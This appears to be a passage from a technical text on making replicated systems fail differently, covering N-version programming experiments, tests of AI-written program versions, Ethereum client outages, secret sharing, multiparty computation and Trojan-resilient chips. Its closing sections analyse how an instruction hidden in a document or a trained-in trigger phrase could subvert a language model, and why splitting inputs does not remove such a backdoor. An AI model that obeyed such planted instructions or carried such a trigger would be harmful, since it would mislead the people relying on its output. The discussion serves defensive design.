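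The Stellar Development Foundation's *State archival issue post-mortem* (2025) reports that a bug in a new storage feature began corrupting data on the Stellar blockchain on 4 September 2025. The bug had corrupted 478 entries by the time the foundation identified the problem 35 days later, on 9 October. The foundation repaired most of them.

Catching such errors requires a separate check of the canary's answer. If the answer divides a bill, a program can add up the shares and compare the sum with the total. But a language model that has followed an instruction hidden in a document may return a well-written recommendation, for which there may be no comparable test.

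## Making replicas fail differently

Diversity means deliberately making replicas different so that their failures are less alike. Operators can introduce differences at several levels, and each level guards against different shared causes of failure.

| What differs | Shared causes it guards against | What the replicas still share |
|---|---|---|
| Operator and location | Power cuts, floods, a careless or dishonest administrator | All the software |
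| Platform (processor and operating system) | A flaw in one platform | The service's own program |
| Memory layout | Attacks that rely on knowing where the program keeps its code or data | The program's logic |
| Independently written code | One team's programming mistakes | The specification |
| AI model | A weakness peculiar to one model's weights | The input, and often much of the training data |

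Making replicas differ at one level does not protect against causes of failure at another. Google ran Service Control in many regions, but every copy ran the same code and read the same blank fields. Diversity can also make data theft easier, because an attacker needs to break into only one replica, and four different programs have more flaws to choose from than four copies of one program.

### N-version programming

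In N-version programming, several teams write a program from the same specification without talking to one another. The system runs all the versions on each input and takes the majority result. Liming Chen and Algirdas Avizienis proposed the method in the late 1970s. Avizienis expected that separate teams would rarely make errors that coincide, and he suggested that voting might let developers spend less on testing each version.

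John Knight of the University of Virginia and Nancy Leveson of the University of California tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1985) describes their experiment with 27 versions, and their better-known journal paper followed in 1986. The program uses radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor missile, based on 15 conditions, most of them geometric. Students at the two universities each wrote a version in Pascal. After passing 200 screening tests, each version processed one million inputs, which the experimenters generated to resemble real use. A version failed on an input if any of its 241 output bits was wrong.

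The programs were individually reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on 0.9 per cent of the inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. If failures had been independent, this would have happened on about 127 inputs, according to a calculation in the Shape of Code blog post *Reliability via N-version programming?*.

Voting still helped. The average version failed about 700 times in a million, and the average group of three, deciding by majority, failed about 40 times. If three versions had each failed at the average single-version rate, independently of one another, the majority would have been wrong only about 1.5 times in a million.

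### The dispute over the experiment

Avizienis and several of his former UCLA students objected that Knight and Leveson had not tested N-version programming as they taught it. They called the programming process casual and the 200 screening tests inadequate, and they thought a six-page specification was too small to allow diversity. In their own experiment, with six programs in six languages, the teams removed 82 faults before acceptance, and only one pair of these was identical.

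In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that the 200 tests only screened programs that their programmers had already tested. Knight and Leveson's versions failed less often than those in every UCLA experiment with published failure rates. The UCLA specification ran to 64 pages because it prescribed algorithms and data structures, which made the programs more alike. Counting identical faults doesn't measure how often programs fail together, because many of the coincident failures in Knight and Leveson's own experiment came from faults that looked unrelated, sometimes in different parts of the program.

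The best evidence on their side is a later NASA experiment with 20 versions, whose results also contradicted the assumption that versions fail independently. The experiment used a development method close to UCLA's, and one of the critics, John Kelly, worked on it.

The critics were right that a stricter process can help. *Review of Software Design Diversity* (Bishop, 1995) describes a flight-control experiment in which 11 of 12 versions had no known faults after two rounds of acceptance testing. With so few faulty programs, a group of three seldom contains two faulty ones. But that improvement comes from better programs, and the remaining faults may still coincide. Bishop concludes that diversity gives the greatest confidence when design faults are already unlikely.

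Knight and Leveson rejected the assumption of independent failures only for the particular problem they studied. They also advised against relying on N-version programming for extreme reliability, such as aviation regulators' limit of one failure in a billion hours.

More testing could not settle whether a system reaches that level. Butler and Finelli (1991), in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, consider versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours. If the versions failed independently, two would fail together about once in ten billion hours. If they actually failed together once in ten million hours, a thousand times as often, engineers who tested them for a hundred years would still most likely see no joint failure, and might conclude that the versions were independent.

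### Why separate teams fail on the same inputs

Eckhardt and Lee showed in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (1985) that versions can fail together even if the teams have no influence on one another. They considered all the programs that programmers might write from a given specification and defined q(x) as the fraction that fail on input x, so q(x) measures how difficult the input is.

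Now pick two of the programs at random. On a particular input x, each fails with probability q(x), and the two picks are independent, so both fail with probability q(x)². The chance that both fail on the next input from a user is the average of q(x)² over all inputs, weighted by how often each occurs. The variance of a quantity is the average of its square minus the square of its average. Therefore

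P(both fail) = mean of q² = (mean of q)² + variance of q.

Independence would give only the first term. The variance is positive whenever some of the inputs that occur are harder than others, so randomly chosen versions then fail together more often than independence predicts.

Suppose that 1 per cent of inputs are difficult and a tenth of all programs fail on each of them, while no program fails on the rest. A randomly chosen program then fails on 0.1 per cent of inputs. If their failures were independent, two such programs would fail together on one input in a million. They actually fail together on a fraction 0.01 × 0.1² of inputs, or one in ten thousand, which is a hundred times as many.

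Identical deterministic copies are the extreme case. Every program in the population is the same, so q(x) is either 0 or 1, and q² equals q. The chance that two copies fail together therefore equals the chance that one fails, so adding copies does not reduce the chance of failure.

If a randomly chosen version has probability q of giving a wrong result on input x, a majority vote among three independently chosen versions is wrong with probability 3q² − 2q³. When q is 0.1, this is 0.028, so voting helps. When q is 0.9, it is 0.972, so voting makes a wrong result more likely. The effect reverses at q = 0.5, and adding more versions strengthens it in both directions. The vote of a large group will almost always be right or wrong according to whether most programs get that input right.

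Independently written versions can share faults that come from their specification. Bishop cites an experiment on nuclear reactor software in which 12 of the 104 faults found came from the specification. After acceptance testing, 18 faults remained, 10 of them from the specification. Testing had removed most of the other faults but few of the specification faults, which versions were likely to share. The Ethereum clients on Sepolia had the same weakness, because separate teams had faithfully implemented the same faulty rule.

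The structure of a problem can also make versions with unrelated faults fail together. Suppose a program triggers an alarm if any of several conditions is true, and each of two versions evaluates a different condition wrongly. As long as some other condition is true, the alarm sounds anyway and hides both mistakes. Both mistakes are exposed on the same inputs, those where all the other conditions are false. Bishop calls this error masking. If the other conditions are all false on one input in a hundred, the versions fail together about a hundred times as often as they would if their failures were independent, even if their internal mistakes are independent. The missile program contains many such combinations, so Bishop suspects that it may be close to a worst case for this effect.

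### Methods with different weaknesses

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that all versions come from one population. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to versions that teams develop by different methods. An input that is hard for one method may be easy for another, so each method has its own difficulty function, q₁ and q₂. The chance that a version from each fails on the same input is

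P(both fail) = mean of q₁q₂ = (mean of q₁) × (mean of q₂) + covariance of q₁ and q₂.

A covariance, unlike a variance, can be negative. Suppose that half of all inputs are long and half are short. Programs from the first method fail on 2 per cent of long inputs and never on short ones, and programs from the second method do the reverse. Each program fails on 1 per cent of all inputs, so if failures were independent, two programs would fail together on one input in ten thousand. Two programs from different methods never fail together, while two from the same method do so on two inputs in ten thousand.

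Bishop reports that real faults can behave this way. In a follow-up to a project by teams in England, Norway and Finland, researchers switched individual faults on and off in reactor protection programs and measured how often each pair of faults caused failures together. Some pairs did so far less often than independence predicts. In those pairs, one program's fault could only turn a correct 0 into a 1, and the other's could only turn a correct 1 into a 0, so both programs could never be wrong at once. Other pairs in the same programs caused failures together far more often than predicted.

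*The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* distinguishes natural diversity, which arises when teams work as they like, from forced diversity, in which a higher authority makes them use different methods. But when forcing diversity, nobody knows beforehand which methods have opposite weaknesses. Bishop found that using different programming languages, an obvious choice, made little difference to how many faults versions shared.

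A more radical option is to give the components different tasks. A nuclear plant can rely on control rods, boron in the cooling water and a concrete containment building, which work in different ways. Bishop recommends differences of this kind as a defence against a wrong requirement, because every version that correctly implemented the requirement would repeat the error.

### Programs written by AI agents

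N-version programming was long limited to a few critical systems because paying several teams was expensive. Language models can now write extra versions cheaply, and two studies from 2026 tested whether those versions fail independently.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with coding agents, AI systems that write and test programs. They gave the original specification to 23 models running in five agent systems and asked each for one version each in Python, Rust and Pascal. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 screening tests and were then tested on a million inputs.

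At least two versions failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 that independence predicts. Using different languages hardly helped. In each of the three languages, at least two versions failed together on 419 of these 429 inputs, so the shared failures occurred on nearly the same inputs in all three. The most common mistake was in checking whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many versions calculated the circle that passes through all three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. The difference is large when the points are almost in a line. For example, the points (0, 0), (2, 0) and (1, 0.1) fit in a circle of radius 1, but the circle through all three has a radius of about 5.

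Ron and colleagues then simulated majority voting in all 17,296 possible groups of three versions. The mean number of failures fell from 387 for a single version to 131 for a group, and 11,844 groups never failed. They regard this as strong evidence that N-version programming with agents is useful.

The improvement is real, but much of it comes from one very unreliable version and the many versions that never failed. The unreliable version failed 10,469 times, and without it the mean for a single version would be about 173. Voting easily masks the failures of such an outlier. Also, 27 of the 48 versions never failed, and any group with two of them always produces a correct majority. Such groups make up 10,296 of the 11,844 with perfect scores. Of the other 7,000 groups, which contain at least two faulty versions, 1,548 had perfect scores because no two members ever failed on the same input,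 which is the benefit that advocates of diversity hope for. The worst groups failed 419 times, because voting cannot correct a mistake that two of the three members share.

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) reports a broader study, with 224 programming-contest problems, twelve models, five languages and three prompt styles. The researchers discarded programs that failed basic tests and measured how often the others passed every remaining test for a problem. Single programs did so 88 per cent of the time, groups of three 90 per cent and groups of five 91 per cent.

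They compared these gains with the gains voting would have achieved if failures had been independent. Groups of three achieved 0.43 of that gain and groups of five 0.44. When all the programs came from the same model, the figures fell to 0.27 and 0.24. Mixing models helped much more than mixing languages, and changing the prompt made almost no difference. The researchers also inspected the faulty programs by hand and found that apparent variety could be misleading. For one problem, 34 faulty programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most contained the same underlying mistake.

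In both studies, choosing the best model worked at least as well as voting. The best pairing in the second study solved 97 per cent of problems, while its stronger member, GPT-OSS, solved 98 per cent alone. In the first study, none of the 11 versions that OpenAI's Codex agent contributed failed. Voting is more useful to someone who doesn't know which model is best for the task. Nogueira and colleagues did not test the largest models, so their exact figures may not apply to stronger ones.

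### Inputs chosen by an attacker

All these experiments measure how often versions fail together on inputs not chosen to defeat them. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, use the term "failure set" for the inputs on which a program fails. The program will fail on each of these inputs every time until someone corrects the fault. Random testing estimates how often users happen upon an input in the failure sets of two versions, but an attacker needs only one such input and can send it repeatedly.

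Ron and colleagues drew their million inputs uniformly at random. If two versions fail together on one input in a billion, a test of a million random inputs has about a 0.1 per cent chance of revealing the shared failure. But an attacker with copies of the programs can search for that input directly. For example, someone who knew about the circle mistake would try three points almost in a line.

Nogueira and colleagues used tests generated by another AI system rather than a sample of ordinary use. The tests included boundary values and cases meant to expose weak solutions, but the system did not search for inputs that would defeat a particular group of programs. Failures coincided even more on the boundary cases than on the ordinary ones, which is a bad sign for defenders because attackers often start with unusual inputs.

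Diversity still makes the attacker's work harder. Any input that makes the program fail will defeat three identical copies, but defeating three different versions requires an input that makes at least two of them fail. Such an input may not exist, though counting random failures can't rule it out.

For some attacks, designers can guarantee that replicas fail differently. In 2006 Benjamin Cox, David Evans and colleagues at the University of Virginia, including Knight, described N-variant systems, which run two or more variants of a program on the same input. The designers construct the variants so that no input of a certain kind can compromise all of them. In one design, the first variant uses only the lower half of the available memory addresses and the second uses only the upper half. Many attacks replace an address stored in the program with one the attacker chooses. Any complete address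 the attacker supplies is invalid in one variant, which crashes when it tries to use that address. A monitor detects the difference and stops the system before the other variant can do harm.

The protection holds even if the attacker knows exactly how both variants work, because it doesn't depend on a secret. Ordinary randomisation of memory layout, by contrast, fails if the attacker learns or guesses the layout.

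The guarantee covers only attacks that need a complete memory address. If both variants contain the same faulty permission check, a request that exploits it produces the same wrong result in each, and the monitor detects nothing. Stopping the system when an attack is detected also interrupts the service, so an attacker who only wants to cause an outage can still succeed.

### Different programs behind one interface

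Diverse programs are awkward to combine with state machine replication, because two correct ones may round a number differently or list the same files in a different order. Bishop gives the example of a railway control system that may let either of two trains go first. Both choices are safe, but all the versions must make the same one. Designers can make the programs compare intermediate results at fixed points, but then every team must organise the calculation in the same way, which makes the programs less diverse.

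In 2001 Rodrigo Rodrigues, Castro and Liskov published BASE, an extension of PBFT that lets each replica run a different existing program. The designers first define an abstract version of the service that leaves out details on which the programs may legitimately differ. Each replica has a wrapper, a small program that translates between the replica's software and the abstract version.

The main example was a file service whose replicas could run on different operating systems. Each system has its own internal identifiers for files, so the wrapper gives clients a common identifier and keeps a table of the local ones. It also sorts directory listings into one order and uses times the replicas have agreed on instead of each machine's clock. Replicas can compare their states in the abstract form, and a damaged replica can recover by fetching the abstract state from replicas that run different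 software.

BASE avoids the cost of commissioning several programs by using existing ones. It works best where several suppliers implement the same standard. A mistake in the abstract specification or in code that the wrappers share can still affect every replica.

Mixing operating systems protects replicas only to the extent that the systems have different flaws. In 2011 Miguel Garcia, Alysson Bessani and colleagues examined about 15 years of records in the US National Vulnerability Database for 11 operating systems. Several combinations had few recorded vulnerabilities in common, although systems from the same family shared many more. This supports mixing operating systems, but the database contains only flaws that someone has discovered and reported, and an attacker may know of others.

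### Ethereum's clients in 2023 and 2025

Ethereum is a large working example of independently written code, because its validators can choose among several clients. *Mainnet postmortems*, by Offchain Labs, which develops the consensus client Prysm, describes two occasions when similar messages overloaded clients. On the first, the network stopped finalising blocks despite this diversity.

In May 2023, many validators sent votes that referred to an old block. Such votes are valid, and some clients send them when their execution client stops responding. The Prysm client had to reconstruct an earlier state of the network to check each one, which took a lot of computation. So many votes arrived that Prysm nodes could no longer do their normal work. Teku, a separately written client, had the same weakness.

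Prysm ran on about a third of the network, but participation in voting fell to 40 per cent on 11 May and to 31 per cent the next day. Finality stopped for four epochs on the first day and nine on the second. The network recovered without intervention, partly because the Lighthouse client discarded the troublesome votes and kept working. Prysm's developers had chosen to process those votes so that their client could follow several competing chains if the network split. Offchain Labs acknowledged that Lighthouse's choice worked better this time, but thought it would have caused trouble if the network had split.

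On 4 December 2025, votes from nodes that had probably fallen behind caused a similar problem. A recent change to Prysm made it recompute old states to check these votes, and some nodes tried to do so for the same checkpoint more than 700 times at once. The faulty code had run on test networks for a month without trouble. This time nearly all Prysm nodes failed, but the other clients kept working.

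Participation fell to about 75 per cent, still above the two thirds that finality requires, so the network kept finalising blocks. Over 42 epochs, or about four and a half hours, validators missed 248 of 1,344 blocks and lost about 382 ether in rewards. The developers found that an existing setting avoided the problem, and most operators who used it reported an immediate improvement.

Offchain Labs credits client diversity with sparing users any noticeable disruption. But the number of clients matters less than how validators are distributed among them, and nobody assigns validators to clients. By 12 December, Lighthouse may have had more than 56 per cent of the network. That share is large enough for a crash in Lighthouse alone to stop finality, and it is not far below the two thirds at which a bug could finalise an invalid chain.

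## Splitting an input so that no component sees all of it

In an ordinary replicated service, even one with diverse replicas, every replica reads the whole request and can leak it or be triggered by it. Designers can instead split each input into random-looking pieces, give each machine one piece, and have the machines compute the answer without reassembling the input.

The technique began as a way to store cryptographic keys. A key kept in one place is easy to lose, but Adi Shamir pointed out in *How to Share a Secret* (1979) that keeping copies in several places makes a breach more likely. He quotes a textbook puzzle about eleven scientists who want a cabinet to open only when at least six of them are present. They would need 462 ordinary locks, and each scientist would carry 252 keys.

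### Shamir's scheme

Secret sharing splits a value into shares so that a set number of them recovers the value and fewer reveal nothing about it. Suppose the secret is 5 and the owner wants any two of three servers to be able to recover it. The owner picks a random number, say 3, and forms the line 5 + 3x, with all calculations done modulo 11, which means keeping only the remainder after division by 11. Server 1 receives the value at x = 1, which is 8. Server 2 receives the value at x = 2, where 11 becomes 0. Server 3 receives the value at x = 3, where 14 becomes 3.

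Two points determine a line, so servers 1 and 2 can recover the secret together. They subtract 8 from 0 to get the slope, −8, which is the same as 3 modulo 11. Going back one step from x = 1 to x = 0 gives 8 − 3 = 5, the secret.

Server 1's share shows only that the line has the value 8 at x = 1. The secret could be 0 with a slope of 8, or 1 with a slope of 7, and so on. Exactly one slope fits each of the eleven possible secrets, and the owner chose the slope at random, so all eleven remain equally likely. No amount of computing power can narrow them down. With ordinary arithmetic and a positive slope, a share of 8 would have ruled out every secret above 8.

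To require k shares instead of two, the owner uses a polynomial of degree k − 1 with random coefficients. If there are 2k − 1 shares, the owner can lose k − 1 of them and still recover the secret, while a thief who steals k − 1 learns nothing. The owner can also issue fresh shares of the same secret from time to time, so that a thief cannot combine old shares with new ones.

Recovery is harder if a server may report a false share. Suppose server 2 reports 4 instead of 0. The three points no longer lie on one line, so a share must be false, but the three pairs of servers give three different secrets (1, 5 and 6) and nothing shows which is right. A fourth server, whose share is 6, makes it possible to identify the correct secret, because the three correct points lie on one line and no other line passes through more than two of the four points. In general, if f shares must reveal nothing about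 the secret and up to f shares may be false, correct recovery takes 3f + 1 shares.

### Computing on shares

In secure multiparty computation, several parties compute a function of shared inputs without any of them seeing those inputs. Ben-Or, Goldwasser and Wigderson (1988), in *Completeness Theorems for Non-Cryptographic Fault-Tolerant Distributed Computation*, showed how to use secret sharing to do this for any function. They express the function as a series of additions and multiplications, and the parties carry out each one on their shares.

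Suppose the three servers hold shares of 5, as above, and also shares of 2 from the line 2 + 4x.

| | Server 1 | Server 2 | Server 3 | Hidden value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares of the first number | 8 | 0 | 3 | 5 |
| Shares of the second number | 6 | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| Sum of the two shares | 3 | 10 | 6 | 7 |
| Product of the two shares | 4 | 0 | 9 | 10 |

To add the numbers, each server adds its own two shares, without exchanging messages with the others. The results lie on the line 7 + 7x, so they are valid shares of 7.

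Multiplication starts the same way, but the product of two lines is a curve of degree 2, here 10 + 4x + x². Recovering the 10 now takes all three shares instead of two. Another multiplication would raise the degree again, and three servers would no longer have enough points to determine the curve. The servers therefore have to replace the curve with a line that hides the same number.

*Secure Multiparty Computation* (Lindell, 2021) describes a convenient method. Beforehand, the servers prepare shares of a random number r in two forms, one from a line and one from a curve of degree 2. Each server contributes part of r, so none of them knows it. After a multiplication, each server subtracts its share of r on the curve from its share of the product. The servers then reveal these differences to one another and recover 10 − r. If r is 4, they learn 6, but they can't infer anything about the product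 from it because they don't know r. Each server then adds 6 to its share of r on the line. The new shares lie on a line that hides 4 + 6 = 10.

At the end, the servers send their shares of the answer to whoever should receive it. The answer may itself reveal an input. Lindell gives the example of two people who compute the average of their salaries, from which each can work out what the other earns.

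### How many parties may be corrupt

Ben-Or and colleagues proved two limits on how many of n parties can be corrupt. If corrupt parties follow the protocol and only pool what they see, the computation stays private as long as they number fewer than n/2. If they may misbehave in any way, they must number fewer than n/3 for the result to be both private and correct.

The first limit comes from multiplication. To keep inputs private from f parties, the shares must lie on a polynomial of degree f. Multiplying two such polynomials gives one of degree 2f, which takes 2f + 1 points to determine. No other method avoids this limit for every function. For example, two parties who each hold one bit cannot find out whether at least one bit is 1 without leaking more than the answer, unless they use cryptography.

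A misbehaving party might hand out shares of its input that don't lie on any suitable polynomial, so different groups would recover different numbers. To prevent this, Ben-Or and colleagues have each party hide its input in a polynomial with two variables and give every other party one row and one column of the resulting grid. Any two parties can then compare the values where their rows and columns cross, which should match, and complain publicly if they differ. If more than f parties complain in the end, everyone replaces the input with zero. Misbehaving parties might also send false shares later in the computation, but 3f + 1 parties have enough shares to correct up to f false ones.

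No protocol can tolerate a third or more corrupt parties without further assumptions, because agreement is one of the functions the parties might want to compute. If they could compute every function with a third of them corrupt, they could solve the problem of three generals and one traitor, which is impossible. The 1988 paper was an extended abstract and omitted many details of the proof that the protocol works when fewer than a third are corrupt. *A Full Proof of the BGW Protocol for Perfectly-Secure Multiparty Computation* (Asharov and Lindell, 2011) supplied them.

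A broadcast channel guarantees that everyone receives the same message from a sender, which removes the difficulty with agreement. Ben-Or and colleagues found that even with a broadcast channel, a protocol that never makes an error needs more than two thirds of the parties to be honest. Rabin and Ben-Or showed in *Verifiable Secret Sharing and Multiparty Protocols with Honest Majority* that an honest majority is enough if the parties have a broadcast channel and accept a tiny probability of error.

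Their main tool lets a recipient recognise a false share. The dealer gives the holder of a share s an extra random number y, and gives the recipient two numbers, b and c, chosen so that s + by = c. For example, if s = 8, y = 2 and b = 4, then c is 16, which is 5 modulo 11. The recipient learns nothing about s until the share arrives, and can then check the equation. A holder who wants to pass off 9 as the share must also supply a new y that satisfies the equation, which requires guessing b. The chance of guessing correctly is 1 in 10 here, and negligible with a large prime in place of 11. Because the recipient can discard false shares, 2f + 1 parties are enough to supply f + 1 true ones. Cramer (1998), in *Efficient Multiparty Computations with Dishonest Minority*, reports that one part of the protocol was insecure against an attacker who chooses whom to corrupt as the protocol runs, and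 presents a secure replacement.

Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson had shown in *Completeness Theorem for Protocols with Honest Majority* that cryptography also raises the limit to n/2. The protection then depends on the attacker being unable to solve certain mathematical problems. On a synchronous network, signed messages like those in the Byzantine generals problem can replace a broadcast channel.

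Other cryptographic protocols can keep inputs private when half or more of the parties are corrupt, but Lindell notes that they can't guarantee an answer. Corrupt parties may stop the computation, possibly after learning the result themselves. According to Ishai, Kushilevitz and colleagues, protocols designed for an honest majority lose all their security once that majority is gone. For example, if five servers use Shamir's scheme with polynomials of degree 2, any three of them can combine their shares and read every input.

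### The cost of running a language model on shares

Multiparty computation is practical for small functions. Lindell reports that in 2017 the Boston Women's Workforce Council used it to compile pay statistics for 166,705 employees of 114 companies. Multiparty computation is far slower for language models. *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference* (Das, Azad and Saxena, 2026) examines 62 systems that run such models on hidden inputs, using secret sharing, computation on encrypted data or both.

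One of these systems, PUMA, divides the work among three servers. With a model of 7 billion parameters, it takes 164 seconds and 2.1 gigabytes of communication to produce each token (a word or part of a word). *From Models to Services* (2026) puts the time at about five minutes per token, whereas Das and colleagues leave out the initial processing of the prompt. At 164 seconds per token, a 200-token reply would take about nine hours.

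Das and colleagues project that PUMA would need about 27 minutes per token for a model with 70 billion parameters. An ordinary computer with graphics processors takes tens of milliseconds. SIGMA, a faster system, would need about two minutes, but only after a trusted dealer had supplied 1.4 terabytes of prepared random data. Sending that data over a fast local network would take about another 20 minutes. These are projections because nobody has run a model that large under full cryptographic protection. The largest model run that way has had 13 billion parameters since 2024, while the largest public models have more than a trillion.

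The slowness comes mainly from functions such as softmax, which take little time in an ordinary run. A language model spends most of its computing on multiplying large tables of numbers, and servers can do that on shares with few exchanges of messages. Between those multiplications, the model uses softmax to turn scores into proportions. Softmax requires exponentials and division, which take many rounds of messages to compute from additions and multiplications.

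Most of these systems also offer less protection than a Byzantine-fault-tolerant service would need. Fifty-five of the 62 assume that corrupt parties follow the protocol and only try to learn secrets, while four allow for parties that deviate from it. Many involve only a customer and a provider, so there is no honest majority to finish the work if one stops. *Private Transformer Inference in MLaaS* (2025) notes that a participant who refuses to send data can prevent an answer, although the data stay private.

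### What a correct computation guarantees

The standard definition of security compares a protocol with an imaginary computation in which everyone sends an input to a trusted party, which computes the agreed function and returns the answers. The protocol is secure if an attacker can do no more harm in it than in the imaginary computation. Correctness therefore means that corrupt parties can't make the result differ from the agreed function of the inputs.

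The definition places no condition on the inputs. In Lindell's example, two people want to know which of them earns more. One of them can follow the protocol faithfully and still win by entering the highest possible salary. The parties can add checks to the function, such as requiring an employer's signature on each figure, but these work only for conditions they can specify exactly.

The definition also does not require the agreed function to be correct. A secure protocol gives the same answer as a trusted party running the program, so if the program is wrong on some input, the protocol will be too. Splitting an input can prevent a component from misbehaving when it sees that input, but it cannot correct a function that is wrong on it.

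### A chip with a hidden trigger

Companies that design chips often pay another firm to manufacture them. A dishonest manufacturer could add circuitry that makes a chip misbehave when it receives a secret input (a "cheat code") or after a certain number of uses (a "time bomb").

Chakraborty, Dziembowski and colleagues, in *Trojan-Resilience without Cryptography*, proved a limit on what a buyer can achieve by testing several chips and comparing their outputs. Suppose a manufacturer makes three chips that all give the same wrong outputs on one in ten million inputs, chosen at random and kept secret. If the buyer tests each chip on a million inputs, there is about a 74 per cent chance that the tests find nothing. Comparing the chips in use doesn't reveal the fault either, because their wrong outputs match. Chakraborty and colleagues offer a simple design with 12 copies that keeps the share of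 wrong outputs very small, but its guarantee requires inputs that arrive at random, and an attacker who knows an input that triggers a wrong output could send it every time.

*Private Circuits III* (Dziembowski, Faust and Standaert, 2016) describes a way to prevent the chips from seeing the cheat code. *Implementing Trojan-Resilient Hardware from (Mostly) Untrusted Components Designed by Colluding Manufacturers* (Bronchain, Dassy and colleagues, 2018) explains how the design works and reports on a prototype. A small trusted circuit, the master, splits each input into three random-looking shares and sends them to a group of three untrusted chips. The chips compute the function on the shares, exchanging messages only through the master. Several groups do this with separately chosen shares. The master combines the outputs within each group into an answer, then takes the majority answer across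 groups.

An attacker may choose the input, but the master's random numbers determine what each chip receives, so the attacker cannot send a chip a cheat code. A chip might still be built to misbehave on some random values, but the buyer tests it beforehand with the same kind of values. A chip that misbehaves often enough to matter in use will probably also misbehave during testing.

Time bombs require another precaution. The buyer tests each group a secret random number of times, up to a maximum of T, and then uses it at most U times. The manufacturer has to decide in advance when a chip will start to misbehave. If it starts too early, the tests reveal it, and if it starts too late, the buyer has already stopped using the chip. The chance that it starts during the period of use is at most U/T.

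The final answer changes only if a majority of the groups fail during the same period. Bronchain and colleagues give the probability of a wrong output as at most (4U/T) raised to the power of the number of groups in a majority. With four million tests (T), a thousand uses (U) and five groups, this is (1/1,000)³, or one in a billion. Dziembowski and colleagues corrected the statement of a theorem in 2020, after that account was written, so the exact bound may need adjusting.

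All the untrusted chips can come from one dishonest manufacturer, whereas diversity depends on different makers having different flaws. The buyer chooses the shares and the numbers of tests at random, which makes the chips' failures unlikely to coincide. Voting among the groups then reduces the risk as it would for independent faults.

The prototype used programmable chips to encrypt data with AES, a standard cipher. The parts for one group and its master cost 120 dollars, and it encrypted 2.3 megabits per second. Bronchain and colleagues estimated that a version with 13 groups and faster connections would cost 640 dollars. After a week of testing, it could encrypt one gigabit with an error probability of at most 2⁻⁸⁹. One gigabit is only 125 megabytes, so having to test the chips far more often than they are used is a serious restriction. The buyer must also trust the master, though it needs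 only a few hundred logic gates, about a tenth as many as the smallest published AES circuits. The design doesn't cover triggers that work through physical signals outside the chip's normal inputs and outputs.

The method works because the buyer knows what the chips should compute. AES has a public specification, so a tester can tell whether an output is correct. If the specification itself contained a cheat code, the chips would compute the forbidden result on shares, pass every test and return that result by unanimous vote.

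### A classifier with an adversarial example

An adversarial example is an input designed to make a trained model give a wrong answer. A very simple spam filter might multiply the number of links in a message by 3, subtract the number of words that are common in ordinary mail, and block the message if the result is above zero. A spammer's message with two links and no such words scores 6, so the filter blocks it. If the spammer adds seven common words, the score falls to −1 and the filter lets the message through.

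Suppose three servers run this filter on shares. None of them sees how many links or common words the message contains, so none can misbehave in response to those counts. They multiply, subtract and compare as the filter prescribes, and wrongly let the message through. A suitable protocol would stop one server from changing the result, but it would not correct the filter's error.

The tests that protect the chip buyer wouldn't help either, because they would compare the servers' output with that of the filter run on a single trusted machine, and the two would match. Testing the filter against human judgements of what counts as spam could reveal the weakness, but only if some of the test messages resembled the spammer's. Secret sharing also makes it harder to use the ordinary defence of searching messages for known tricks. A server that holds only shares cannot do this, so the designers would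 have to make the search part of the function.

The same reasoning applies to a language model that assesses a document. Splitting the document among seven servers could keep a compromised server from reading it, or from reacting to a phrase the attacker chose as a signal. But together the servers compute what the model would have written after reading the whole document, so if an instruction hidden in the text would have subverted an ordinary copy of the model, the servers produce the same subverted recommendation.

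Whether splitting the input helps therefore depends on where the backdoor is. If an attacker has tampered with a server's chips or the software that runs the model, the trigger phrase never reaches the tampered part in readable form. If the attacker has trained the model to respond to the phrase, that response is part of the function the servers compute, so they reproduce it. Correcting it requires a different computation, such as running a faulty program on random inputs whose outputs together give the right result, or Christiano's meta-execution, which breaks a task into small pieces for separate copies of a model.

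## Asking identical copies randomised questions

A small trusted program, the corrector, can use identical copies of a faulty program to get the right answer to an attacker's question. It sends the copies random questions instead of the attacker's and works out the answer from their replies. Unlike computation on secret shares, this can correct the program's error, because the copies run only on random inputs, which rarely include the attacker's. The method works only for functions with a suitable mathematical structure.

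### Adding a random number

Suppose a program is meant to multiply its input by 7 modulo 101. It is right on 100 of the 101 possible inputs, but for the input 20 it returns 0 instead of 39. If an attacker who knows this sends 20 to ten copies of the program, all ten return 0, so their unanimous vote is wrong.

The corrector picks a number r at random from 0 to 100, gets the program's answers for 20 + r and for r, and subtracts the second answer from the first. If r is 50, the program returns 86 for 70 and 47 for 50, and the difference is 39, the correct answer for 20. The subtraction works because 7(x + r) − 7r = 7x.

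The result is wrong only if one of the two questions is 20, which happens for 2 of the 101 possible values of r, 0 and 20. The attacker gains nothing by choosing another number, because whatever x is, x + r is equally likely to be any of the 101 inputs. More generally, if a program for such a function is wrong on 1 per cent of inputs, each question has a 1 per cent chance of being one of them, so for every x the corrector's result is wrong at most 2 per cent of the time.

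To reduce the error further, the corrector repeats the procedure with fresh random numbers and takes the majority result. After five rounds, the majority can be wrong only if at least three rounds are. The chance of this is at most

10 × 0.02³ × 0.98² + 5 × 0.02⁴ × 0.98 + 0.02⁵ ≈ 0.00008,

or 0.008 per cent. This calculation assumes that the rounds fail independently. Knight and Leveson found that separately written programs do not justify such an assumption, but here the corrector's own random choices do, even though every copy has the same fault.

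One copy could answer all ten questions in turn, if each answer depends only on the question being asked. A malicious copy that remembered both x + r and r could subtract them to find x, and then falsify its second answer. The corrector can prevent this by sending the two questions to copies that cannot communicate.

### Self-correctors

A function is random self-reducible if its value at any input follows from its values at other inputs, each of which is uniformly random, meaning equally likely to be any possible input. Erata, Paradise and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Randomized Reductions*, write this as

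f(x) = p(x, r, f(u₁), …, f(u_k)),

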